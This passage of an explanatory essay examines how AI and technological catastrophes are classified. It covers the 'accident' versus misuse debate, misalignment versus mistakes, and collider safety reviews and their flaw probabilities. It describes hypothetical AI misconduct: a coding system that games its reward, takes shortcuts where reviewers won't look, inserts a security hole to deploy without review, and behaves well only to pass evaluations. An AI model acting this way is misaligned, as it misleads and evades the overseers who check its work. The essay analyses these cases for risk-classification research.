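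Few real failures would qualify as accidents. The same passage criticizes AI developers for often following the consumer-software habit of moving fast and breaking things instead of adopting the safety norms of high-stakes industries. If such a developer releases a system that hurts people, the harm is not an accident by the passage's definition, because the developer hasn't followed reasonable practice. It would not be misuse either, since nobody intended it, and it would be misalignment only if the system knowingly acted against the developer's intent. The passage's spaceflight example, the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft over a missing hyphen, is also doubtful, because reasonable practice would arguably include checking for missing characters.

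*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines the 2016 definition through real deployments. It matches three of the original problems to actual cases and looks for aspects of each failure that the framework doesn't adequately address. Such gaps are unsurprising because Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the step in the technical design that went wrong. Anyone who uses their scheme is therefore likely to look for the cause in the design, even where the decision to deploy the system mattered more.

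### The medical campaign against the word

Medicine had a similar argument in 2001, when the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, announced that its publishing group would no longer print "accident" to mean an injury. People often take an accident to be a chance event or an act of God, and so unavoidable. The journal held that most injuries, and the events that lead to them, are predictable and preventable. *Politically correct—or just plain kooky?* (2001), published there two weeks later, explained that most events that injure people follow a series of earlier events in which someone could have intervened.

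Evans had argued in the same journal in 1993 that "crash" only describes what an observer saw, whereas "accident" also seems to explain why it happened, without any evidence. Similarly, when a company calls a harmful AI failure an accident on the day it happens, listeners may take that as a finding about the cause, although no one has investigated yet.

Many readers responded to the campaign by accusing the journal of political correctness. Barry Pless, who wrote the editorial with Ron Davis, recalled in BMJ's *NYPD joins in banning the A word* (2013) that it drew many critical letters and that many editors ignored it. The only strong allies he remembered were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. By 2013, however, the New York Police Department was about to drop the word "accident" from its official reports of car injuries.

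*Injuries are not accidents* makes a stronger claim for changing the vocabulary. It cites a 1986 prediction that preventive practices would cut injuries and costs from traffic by 75 per cent, and injuries at home by 50 per cent. Neither reduction happened, and the article suggests this is partly because people still think of injuries as accidents. The failed prediction is weak evidence for that, since prevention also depends on money, laws and enforcement, and the prediction may have been too optimistic.

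The medical objection to the word "accident" was that it implies nobody could have foreseen or prevented the injury. Drivers' intent was not in dispute, so the objection doesn't apply to a definition based on lack of intent.

### Krueger's objection

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) makes much the same complaint about AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) His argument has four steps:

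1. "Accident" suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted.
2. The danger from advanced AI is not like that. It is painfully obvious, the people who build and deploy the systems should know about it, and some of them almost certainly do.
3. Good intentions are no excuse for going ahead, and neither is a failure to predict the particular way in which the system went wrong.
4. So people who call the resulting disaster an accident excuse those responsible for it.

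The third step matters because a developer could accept the second and still plead ignorance of the details. Krueger answers that a general warning is enough to make someone responsible. This standard is stricter than asking whether the particular event was a surprise, and it fits the cleaning robot, whose designers can foresee damage without knowing which object will break.

Krueger doesn't think such a disaster would be misuse either, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are somewhat selfish, he writes, and will accept some existential risk in exchange for a large personal benefit. He expects AI developers to deploy their systems negligently unless someone regulates them, as he would with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. He therefore considers most existential risk from AI structural, like the risk from climate change. He thinks it is driven by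 races between developers and by teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe similar pressures on the engineers who disabled an emergency brake before Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018.

After readers replied, Krueger added that he objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. He accepted that "accident" could mean any result that nobody deliberately selected for, but denied that people usually use it that way. In his experience, they act as if it means something unforeseen or unforeseeable. The first step of his argument therefore depends on how people use the word, and he and his critics could offer only their own impressions and a few examples as evidence.

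### What the replies settle

The first step drew the most criticism. John Wentworth replied that he associates "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that somebody failed to mitigate, which he thinks is how industrial accidents usually happen. Erich Grunewald pointed to aviation, where people call every loss of an aircraft an accident even though planes crash regularly and manufacturers take the danger very seriously. He recalled that Nancy Leveson, a leading writer on system safety, defines an accident as roughly an unplanned and undesired loss. By that definition, a loss can be an accident even if an engineer predicted it or somebody was at fault.

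Rohin Shah questioned whether the word "accident" excuses anyone. When a product fails, he wrote, the word sounds to him more like an accusation. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to let people off, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. He agreed with Krueger that "accident" does convey a lack of blame outside the context of products and technology. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that if people blame developers, they will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

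Sebastian Farquhar thought that Krueger's and Wentworth's views were mostly compatible. The disasters Krueger has in mind are negligent but unintended, so they would lie somewhere between accident and misuse on either definition. Lawyers already have terms for some of these intermediate cases, such as recklessness and negligence.

Steven Byrnes argued that people need some word for the distinction that "accident" marks. He contrasted two disasters in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, kills every human. The people who turned it on did not want that to happen in the first disaster, but did in the second. Specialists mostly worry about the first, but he finds that newcomers tend to assume the second, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. Arguing that nobody would want the second disaster does not address worries about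 the first.

Byrnes also gave examples of accidents with someone to blame. A driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare can accidentally drive through the front of a shop. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted down in 1979, assigned a lot of blame. Olivier Coutu replied that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word, and compared it to a child's excuse after breaking a vase. Byrnes accepted that saying "it was an accident" reduces the blame, but he thought it meant only that the child hadn't done it on purpose. The parents would probably accept that the vase broke by accident and still blame the child for not being more careful.

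Byrnes then proposed replacing "accident" everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AGI did not specifically intend or desire, and asked whether Krueger would still object. Krueger answered that the phrase leaves out many risks because it assumes a single system whose code somebody runs. He added that the swap would cause confusion because people often mean something stricter by "accident". Byrnes came to agree that accident and misuse do not cover all the catastrophes AGI could cause. His example was a war in which both sides use AGI and humanity dies in the crossfire, without either side necessarily being a bad actor.

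Another reader suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" would not feel reckless and would conclude that the risk didn't concern them. He also thought the term would start arguments about whose state of mind was worse, when people should be examining the AI system. His main objection to "accident" was that it sounds too minor for something that could destroy the universe. He disliked "disaster" too, because the word also covers deliberate mass killings.

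Bensinger's point also counts a little against sorting by intent, because what the builders wanted is also a fact about their minds. But intent is usually easier to determine than recklessness. A company can credibly show that it did not want its product to kill its customers, while it may take years of litigation to settle whether its managers were reckless.

The replies show that "accident" need not excuse anyone, and that engineers regularly use it for failures with an obvious cause and a culprit. They don't show that the general public hears it that way, and the *BMJ* campaign assumed the opposite. The simplest solution is probably to say "unintentional", which Krueger himself mentioned in the discussion. That word keeps the distinction Byrnes needs and implies less about foresight or blame.

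### Whose intent counts

The word "unintentional" doesn't specify whose intentions matter. Amodei and colleagues mean the designer's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't say, although their example of a car that misreads its surroundings suggests they mean the intentions of the car's makers. When the designer and the user are different people, their intentions can conflict.

Bensinger considers someone who tries to become dictator with the help of an AI system but fails to make the system do what he wants. Bensinger classes the resulting disaster as an accident despite the man's bad intentions, because what people want from an AI system makes no difference if they can't get the system to do it. On this view, a disaster counts as misuse only if it is at least roughly the one someone intended.

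A malicious developer is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind paper replaced accidents with misalignment and mistakes, define misuse as harm that a user intends against the developer's wishes. If the developer builds a system to kill people and the system obeys, nobody has gone against the developer's intent, so the case is neither misuse nor misalignment by their definitions. This is one of the gaps they acknowledge. Yampolskiy does classify this case, and he considers it the most important problem in AI safety because a malicious designer can deliberately build in every fault that others introduce by mistake.

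Yampolskiy's categories include harm that an AI system brings about independently, by modifying itself. If such a system has aims of its own, whether the harm was intended may depend on the system's intentions as well as those of the people involved.

### Misalignment and mistakes

Shah, who had defended the word "accident" in 2023, was first author of the 2025 DeepMind paper, and Farquhar was a co-author. The paper divides unintended failures into misalignment, in which the AI system knows it is causing harm its developer did not intend, and mistakes, in which it does not know this.

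They use "know" in a technical and very broad sense. A harmful output counts as misaligned if the system produced it for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, if a chatbot makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

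Misalignment covers far more than deliberate deception. A lending system that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned if some part of it changes the score according to group membership, even if nothing in it resembles a plan. If training rewards a stock-trading system for profitable fraud and penalizes it only when the fraud is caught, the system might end up with the "honest" belief that its trades were legitimate, and it would still be misaligned.

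This division splits the accidents described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) between misalignment and mistakes. A cleaning robot that covers a mess to earn its reward is misaligned, because faulty training inputs, including a faulty reward, count as intrinsic reasons. The designers' error therefore results in misalignment, while "mistake" now refers to errors by the AI system. A broken vase could be either. It is misalignment if the robot can predict that it will hit the vase but its reward ignores vases, and a mistake if the vase is behind a door where the robot cannot detect it.

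The boundary also depends on what information the system has. If the user had mentioned a dead relative and a chapel earlier in the conversation, a capable chatbot could have inferred that there was a funeral, and the same joke would be misaligned. An investigator would have to establish both what the system did and what it could have predicted, which may be difficult.

Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment because the remedies differ. A system makes mistakes because it lacks ability or information, so making it more capable helps. Developers can also keep it out of situations with extreme stakes, pass its actions through a separate safety check, or deploy it in stages. With misalignment, making the system more capable can make things worse, because better planning helps it pursue a goal its developers don't want. For a given set of inputs, misalignment can in principle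 be found by examining the system alone, but judging the risk of mistakes requires looking at where people use it.

They think that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to do severe harm, since ordinary safety engineering already guards against human error. One of the two exceptions they consider plausible, citing Bostrom's 2019 paper, is an AI system that does scientific research and develops a harmful technology without realizing the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things, which an AI system might have developed unaware of the danger if scientists had not already warned about it. They also imagine a system that designs a new compound with unexpected destructive properties, like ice-nine.

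These cases come closest to Type-0, because the danger lies in the physics or biology and neither the people nor the AI system knows about it. Shah and colleagues' main proposal against misalignment is that human overseers should learn everything the system knows. They point out that this would not help with the compound, since the system doesn't know the compound is destructive either.

### A harmful aim that the developer did not choose

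In one of Shah and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system works against a developer who has good intentions. The developer trains the system to write software. The system submits each change to the code as a pull request, which human programmers review before the change goes live. The developer wants good code, but rewards the system according to how many of its pull requests go live.

During training, writing good code and getting pull requests deployed look like almost the same aim, since good code usually passes review. But the system learns to aim for deployment. It writes efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, even where subtle faults will appear later, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developer sees good performance, gives the system more permissions and watches it less closely. The system then submits a change containing a security hole,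 which later lets it deploy code without review. It goes on to release a great deal of poor code, and its reviewers are now obstacles to deploying more.

The developer intended none of this, so it is an accident by the definitions of Amodei and colleagues and of Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Calling it unforeseen is harder to justify. Shah and colleagues describe specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed reward, as very common and hard to avoid, so a developer should expect some form of it. Shah and colleagues are much less sure that such training would lead a system to develop a long-term goal of its own, and they had seen no example of that as of 2025. The developer could reasonably have been surprised by the security hole and still be at fault for the reward scheme.

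The security hole serves the system's goal, so it is not accidental from the system's side. If a human contractor paid for each accepted change had planted it, people would call it sabotage, even if they also criticized the pay scheme. Like the contractor, the system doesn't want harm for its own sake, but the damage to users is a side effect that it could predict. Krueger wrote in the 2023 discussion that a known side effect is not an accident. He was referring to human developers, but if the same standard applies to the system, the damage is not an accident.

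"Nobody intended it" is ambiguous once AI systems can pursue goals. Harm that an AI system intended but no person did is an accident if "nobody" refers only to people, but not if it also covers AI systems. Byrnes used the first meaning, defining his distinction in terms of the people who turned the system on. Either usage works as long as writers state which one they mean, though "unintended by the developer" is clearer than "accident" in both.

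The classification requires that the system's behaviour depend on information about the harm, or about whether anyone is checking. It does not require consciousness or anything like human purpose, so the question is not confused even if, as some object, software does not really have intentions. People can test for this dependence, for example by varying how attentive the reviewers are and seeing whether the quality of the code changes.

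A strangelet would fail any such test, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what the physicists want, whether they are watching or what harm will follow. The physicists are therefore the only ones whose intentions could matter. Shah and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI system could behave well in order to pass an evaluation, then pursue its own goal once it has more freedom. A strangelet cannot do this. Nobody knows about the danger in the strangelet case, whereas in the pull-request case the developer doesn't know but the information is in the system.

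## Ignorance of a hazard

People can be ignorant of a hazard in several ways, and only some of them make a risk hidden in Bostrom's sense.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, uses the usual definitions from systems safety. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to an unwanted outcome, and an accident is an unwanted outcome that has happened. A worn brake is a hazard even if the car has never crashed, and a driver who knows the brake is worn may still not know when it will fail.

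### Five kinds of ignorance

| What people don't know | Example | Is the risk hidden in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has thought of the hazard | Refrigerant gases and the ozone layer | Yes |
| Experts considered the hazard but ruled it out by mistake | A collider whose safety analysis contains an error | Yes |
| People know the hazard in general, but not when or in which system it will do harm | Car crashes | No, unless they badly underestimate it |
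| Some people know of the hazard, but those who decide do not | The last launch of the space shuttle Challenger | Probably not |
| The system itself conceals the hazard | An AI system that takes shortcuts where reviewers won't look | Only if nobody suspects that such systems conceal things |

A risk is hidden when nobody has thought of the hazard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers put into refrigerators and fire extinguishers without knowing that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer. It argues that preventing AI accidents requires being able to handle "unknown unknowns" that appear after a system's release. Nobody can assess such a hazard in advance, but people can limit how widely they use a new technology while they watch for surprises.

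Experts may also consider a hazard and wrongly rule it out. The sociologist John Downer calls the resulting failure an epistemic accident if the false technical belief was reasonable at the time. His main example is a Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. Castle Bravo would fit his description if it was reasonable to ignore lithium-7. Bostrom's condition that the actors be normally responsible serves much the same purpose as Downer's condition that the belief be reasonable. A Type-0 disaster is roughly an epistemic accident that devastates civilization, except that Bostrom also excludes cases where rivalry drove the decisions.

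Motorists know that cars crash, and roughly how often. They can't say which car will crash tomorrow, but they can weigh the risk against the benefits of driving. A generally known risk like this counts as hidden only if nearly everyone greatly underestimates it, because then people wrongly conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the Challenger explosion of 1986 among failures that designers never anticipated. But the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching because they feared that the rubber seals would not work in the cold. The managers who approved the launch either didn't hear the warning or didn't accept it. It would be odd to call a risk hidden when asking the people who built the part would have revealed it, and ordinary scrutiny surely includes asking them. Bostrom's coordination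 test gives the same answer, since well-coordinated actors would presumably share what they know.

These distinctions bear on how to classify AI failures. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) calls a failure accidental only if nobody foresaw it or could reasonably have done so. If people could have foreseen the failure but did not, it is negligent. If somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, perhaps expecting a milder effect, it is intentional, and if somebody started it to do harm, it is malicious. None of these four classes fits harm that people foresaw and accepted but did not want, such as the few injuries a year that a delivery-robot company expects. That is a serious omission if, as Krueger argues, the main danger from AI is one that its developers can already see.

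### The review of the Brookhaven collider

Physicists have published their reasons for ruling out a strangelet disaster, so readers can examine what such a dismissal rests on. The worry became public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that people had asked whether the machine might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collider might conceivably produce strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible" either, but questions about the collider's safety spread through the media.

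Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from Wilczek and three colleagues. In the resulting *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) assessed the black hole risk by calculating the strength of gravity in a collision, on a scale where a black hole forms at 1. Even with all the collision's energy squeezed into an unrealistically small volume, the result was 10⁻²².

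The case against vacuum decay relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at energies comparable to RHIC's, have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached the Earth by now. If any had triggered vacuum decay, the change would have spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything here. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing 2 × 10¹¹ by 10⁴⁷ gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of disaster. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, and counting only those raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

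Strangelets took up most of the review, because physicists understand strange matter less well. Jaffe and colleagues argued that a disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to be dangerous, those lumps to carry negative charge, and a collision to produce one. A positive strangelet would gather electrons around it, like an ordinary nucleus, and do no harm. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and then attract another. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth.

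They considered each of the four conditions unlikely, especially the production of a dangerous strangelet. A strangelet is cold and dense, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so making one there would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model fitted to earlier experiments, they estimated that the probability of RHIC making a typical dangerous strangelet over its lifetime was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

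They also looked for evidence that did not depend on this theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon's surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But a strangelet made in a head-on collision in RHIC can be almost at rest, while one made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would usually be moving fast and break up before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues therefore had to assume how fast the strangelets would be moving, and their limits also depended on which collisions they counted as similar to RHIC's.

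Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used stars as evidence instead. Some cosmic rays collide with each other in open space and could produce strangelets slow enough for a newly forming star to sweep up. The star would then turn into strange matter in an event resembling a supernova. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, such strangelets must be very rare.

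The table gives the resulting limits for RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The last column shows each limit multiplied by six billion, the world's population at the time.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the probability of disaster | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron striking iron, at the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars: supernova rate | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
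| Moon: nuclei as heavy as gold striking iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron striking iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: nuclei as heavy as gold striking iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit) | – |

The lunar evidence gets weaker as the natural collisions become more like the artificial ones. Jaffe and colleagues took the strongest lunar limit most seriously because they believed that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was a good enough substitute for gold. The limit from stars also doesn't cover a strangelet that decays after, say, a second, which would never reach a star but could last long enough in the laboratory to start growing. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that, on worst-case assumptions, observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit. They thought those assumptions were contrived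 and relied on the theoretical arguments.

### Kent's criticism of the limits

The last column of the table follows a calculation by the physicist Adrian Kent. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he objected that physicists had presented these limits as reassuring without asking how small a risk of destroying the Earth needs to be to be acceptable. He argued that nobody would have let RHIC run if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. If society should be at least as averse to one huge loss as to many small ones, as is usually assumed, then a risk with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad.

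Kent also found plain errors. Dar and colleagues had written that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁸, so their limit allows a chance of about 63 per cent that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they withdrew such remarks and declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

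As Kent understood it, the American government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorization again, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the old text. Some physicists therefore knew of the weakness in the argument, but the officials who had relied on it perhaps did not.

Kent based his suggested standard on British rules for nuclear waste, which required the yearly risk of certain serious events, typically killing fewer than ten people, to stay below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting the loss of future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². Kent admitted that people could reject these figures, for example because they leave out the benefits of the research. He also stressed that these limits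 are not estimates of the true risk, which is zero if current theory is right. His criticism is strongest against the claim that observation alone proved RHIC safe, and he deliberately left the theoretical arguments aside.

A precise number may have no calculation behind it. Kent reports that Compton, in an interview with the writer Pearl Buck, said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. The Los Alamos report contains no such estimate and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and called it far too large.

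### Survival as evidence

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out another weakness in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if vacuum decay destroyed most regions of space every 10,000 years, the few observers left would look back on a long, safe history.

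Tegmark and Bostrom could use the survival of other objects as evidence about strangelets and black holes, since people would still exist if Mars or a distant star had collapsed. Vacuum decay needs a different argument, because it would reach observers at the same moment as any sign of it. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction had become likely. Because the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less often than about once in a billion years. Based on the Brookhaven review, they judged natural collisions at least 1,000 times likelier than accelerators to cause a disaster, so they put the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

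Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that the derivation is fundamentally mistaken. A stray strangelet cannot destroy a planet that has not yet formed, so a steady risk of destruction would threaten early and late planets equally, and the Earth's late formation would not be evidence about the risk. This objection seems right for strangelets and asteroids. It seems less damaging for vacuum decay, which would prevent planets from forming later in the affected region, and vacuum decay was the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. Kent also argued that the factor of 1,000 would be only 10 on conservative assumptions, and denied that a 10⁻¹² risk of losing the Earth was reassuringly small.

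### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the European laboratory CERN raised the question of black holes again. In 1999 Wilczek had dismissed the idea that a collider could make them, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make tiny black holes.

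Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) began *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report that CERN commissioned, with the cosmic-ray comparison. Over the Earth's lifetime, cosmic rays have produced as many collisions at LHC energies or above as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would. The figure is a billion programmes for the Sun and about 10³¹ for the visible universe. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that any black holes made by cosmic rays would move much faster than those made in the collider, and might pass straight through the Earth.

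They addressed this problem with several arguments. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but no experiment has directly detected. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry electric charge, and the charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which still exist. This argument doesn't cover black holes that are both stable and neutral.

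Giddings and Mangano (2008) considered neutral black holes in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. White dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop even these. A black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would consume a white dwarf faster still, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs that are billions of years old. In the remaining theories, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first.

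These arguments answer the doubt about Hawking radiation much better than another calculation based on it would, but they can't cover dangers that nobody has considered. The reviews at Brookhaven and CERN treated black holes and vacuum decay as separate dangers. In *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?*, Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018) studied whether a small black hole could trigger vacuum decay if space has an extra dimension. They found that it could, but that black holes made in colliders would not do so within the ranges they examined. This result is reassuring about the LHC, but it came ten years after the safety report.

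### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody should be that confident in an argument, however good it is. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out the consequences.

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, and never with both, so the two probabilities add up:

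P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things both hold is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that it puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then:

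P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the original estimate would hardly change the total. Even if the report concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the second term remains.

Ord and colleagues tried to estimate how common flaws are. An analysis of biomedical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Neither rate carries over directly to physics, but both are far higher than one in a billion.

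"Probing the Improbable" divides a safety argument into a theory, a model and calculations, any of which can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model was wrong for Castle Bravo, whose designers understood the physics but left out a reaction. The theory was wrong when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. If A means that the argument is sound, and T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculations are good enough for the purpose, then P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

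Dar and colleagues' argument about collider risk took about 30 steps to reach a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far greater than the risk they reported. Ord and colleagues also point out that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety report ignored the bias in treating our survival as evidence of safety.

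Ord and colleagues then asked when the LHC's risk would be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume so low a figure without further argument.

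The estimated chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the weakest part of the paper's case against the LHC. A flawed proof that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous, and most ways physics could differ from current theory would not destroy the planet. The chance might therefore be much lower than 0.15 per cent, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. Ord and colleagues say their figures are only illustrative.

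"Probing the Improbable" considers two other objections. The first is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as well as raise it, but a reported risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The second, more serious objection is that the paper's reasoning would forbid everything, since even dropping a pencil might have some unknown effect. The paper replies that, with no plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. It also applies its formula to its own argument. If there were a 90 per cent chance that its method was wrong and the report's one in a billion was right, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million.

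As a remedy, they recommend independent arguments, because then several would have to fail together. The LHC report used evidence from white dwarfs as a backup in case the theory of Hawking radiation was wrong. Kent warns that such arguments may be less independent than they look, since the limits from observation also depend on theoretical assumptions.

### An AI developer's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that these cases usually make yes-or-no claims, for example that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Decision-makers still have to ask how likely the claim is to be true. The paper applies the Assurance 2.0 framework, which checks that the argument is logically sound and complete and expresses confidence in its main claim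 as a probability. The paper tests the framework on an "inability" argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the skills to help cyberattackers much.

In such a case, most of the risk would come from the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound inability argument would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system enables a major cyberattack. Reviewers see a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and a 10 per cent chance of a major attack if the argument is flawed. The formula then gives a risk of 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5 per cent, roughly 50 times the figure for a sound argument. The developer would gain much more by looking for a flaw than by running more tests of the same kind to lower the 1 in 10,000 figure, which would barely change the total.

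A flaw in an inability argument is probably more likely to lead to harm than a flaw in a collider's safety argument. The collider is probably still harmless even if a proof that black holes evaporate turns out to be wrong. When an inability argument is wrong, the AI system may well have the skill in question, and some people would like to use it.

A developer's argument that its AI system is safe can also be divided into theory, model and calculation. The theory might be that a system with a dangerous skill will show it when testers ask. The model would be a set of test tasks that are supposed to resemble real attacks, and the calculations would be the scoring. A dozen different test sets might all give the same result without making the argument much more reliable, because they would all fail together if the theory was wrong.

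A developer can rely less on such arguments by removing the hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that inherently safe design, in which the dangerous condition never exists, is better than controlling the danger, and that AI research gives it too little attention. For example, a coding system that is blocked from releasing its own code would have to get around the restriction to do so, whatever its aims. The developer still has to argue that the restriction works, but that is a narrower claim than one about everything the system might try to do.

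### Are AI hazards hidden?

The general hazards of AI are publicly known. Amodei and colleagues described flawed objectives in 2016, and Bostrom used a race to build superintelligence as an example in the 2019 paper that defined Type-0. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

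Physicists who reviewed the colliders considered a disaster practically impossible, and one would have surprised nearly all of them. By contrast, a large minority of AI researchers would not be surprised that an AI disaster had happened. They might be surprised by the date or the particular system, just as motorists know that crashes happen but not when or where the next one will be.

Expert opinion is divided, however, so some people must be badly wrong. Suppose a system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, but its developer sincerely puts the chance at one in a thousand. The risk doesn't seem hidden, even though the developer has badly underestimated it. Bostrom's actors go ahead after ordinary scrutiny, and it is hard to see how a developer who applied ordinary scrutiny could ignore warnings from so many specialists. The case would be closer to Type-0 if there had been few warnings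 or if the specialists had agreed that the danger was negligible.

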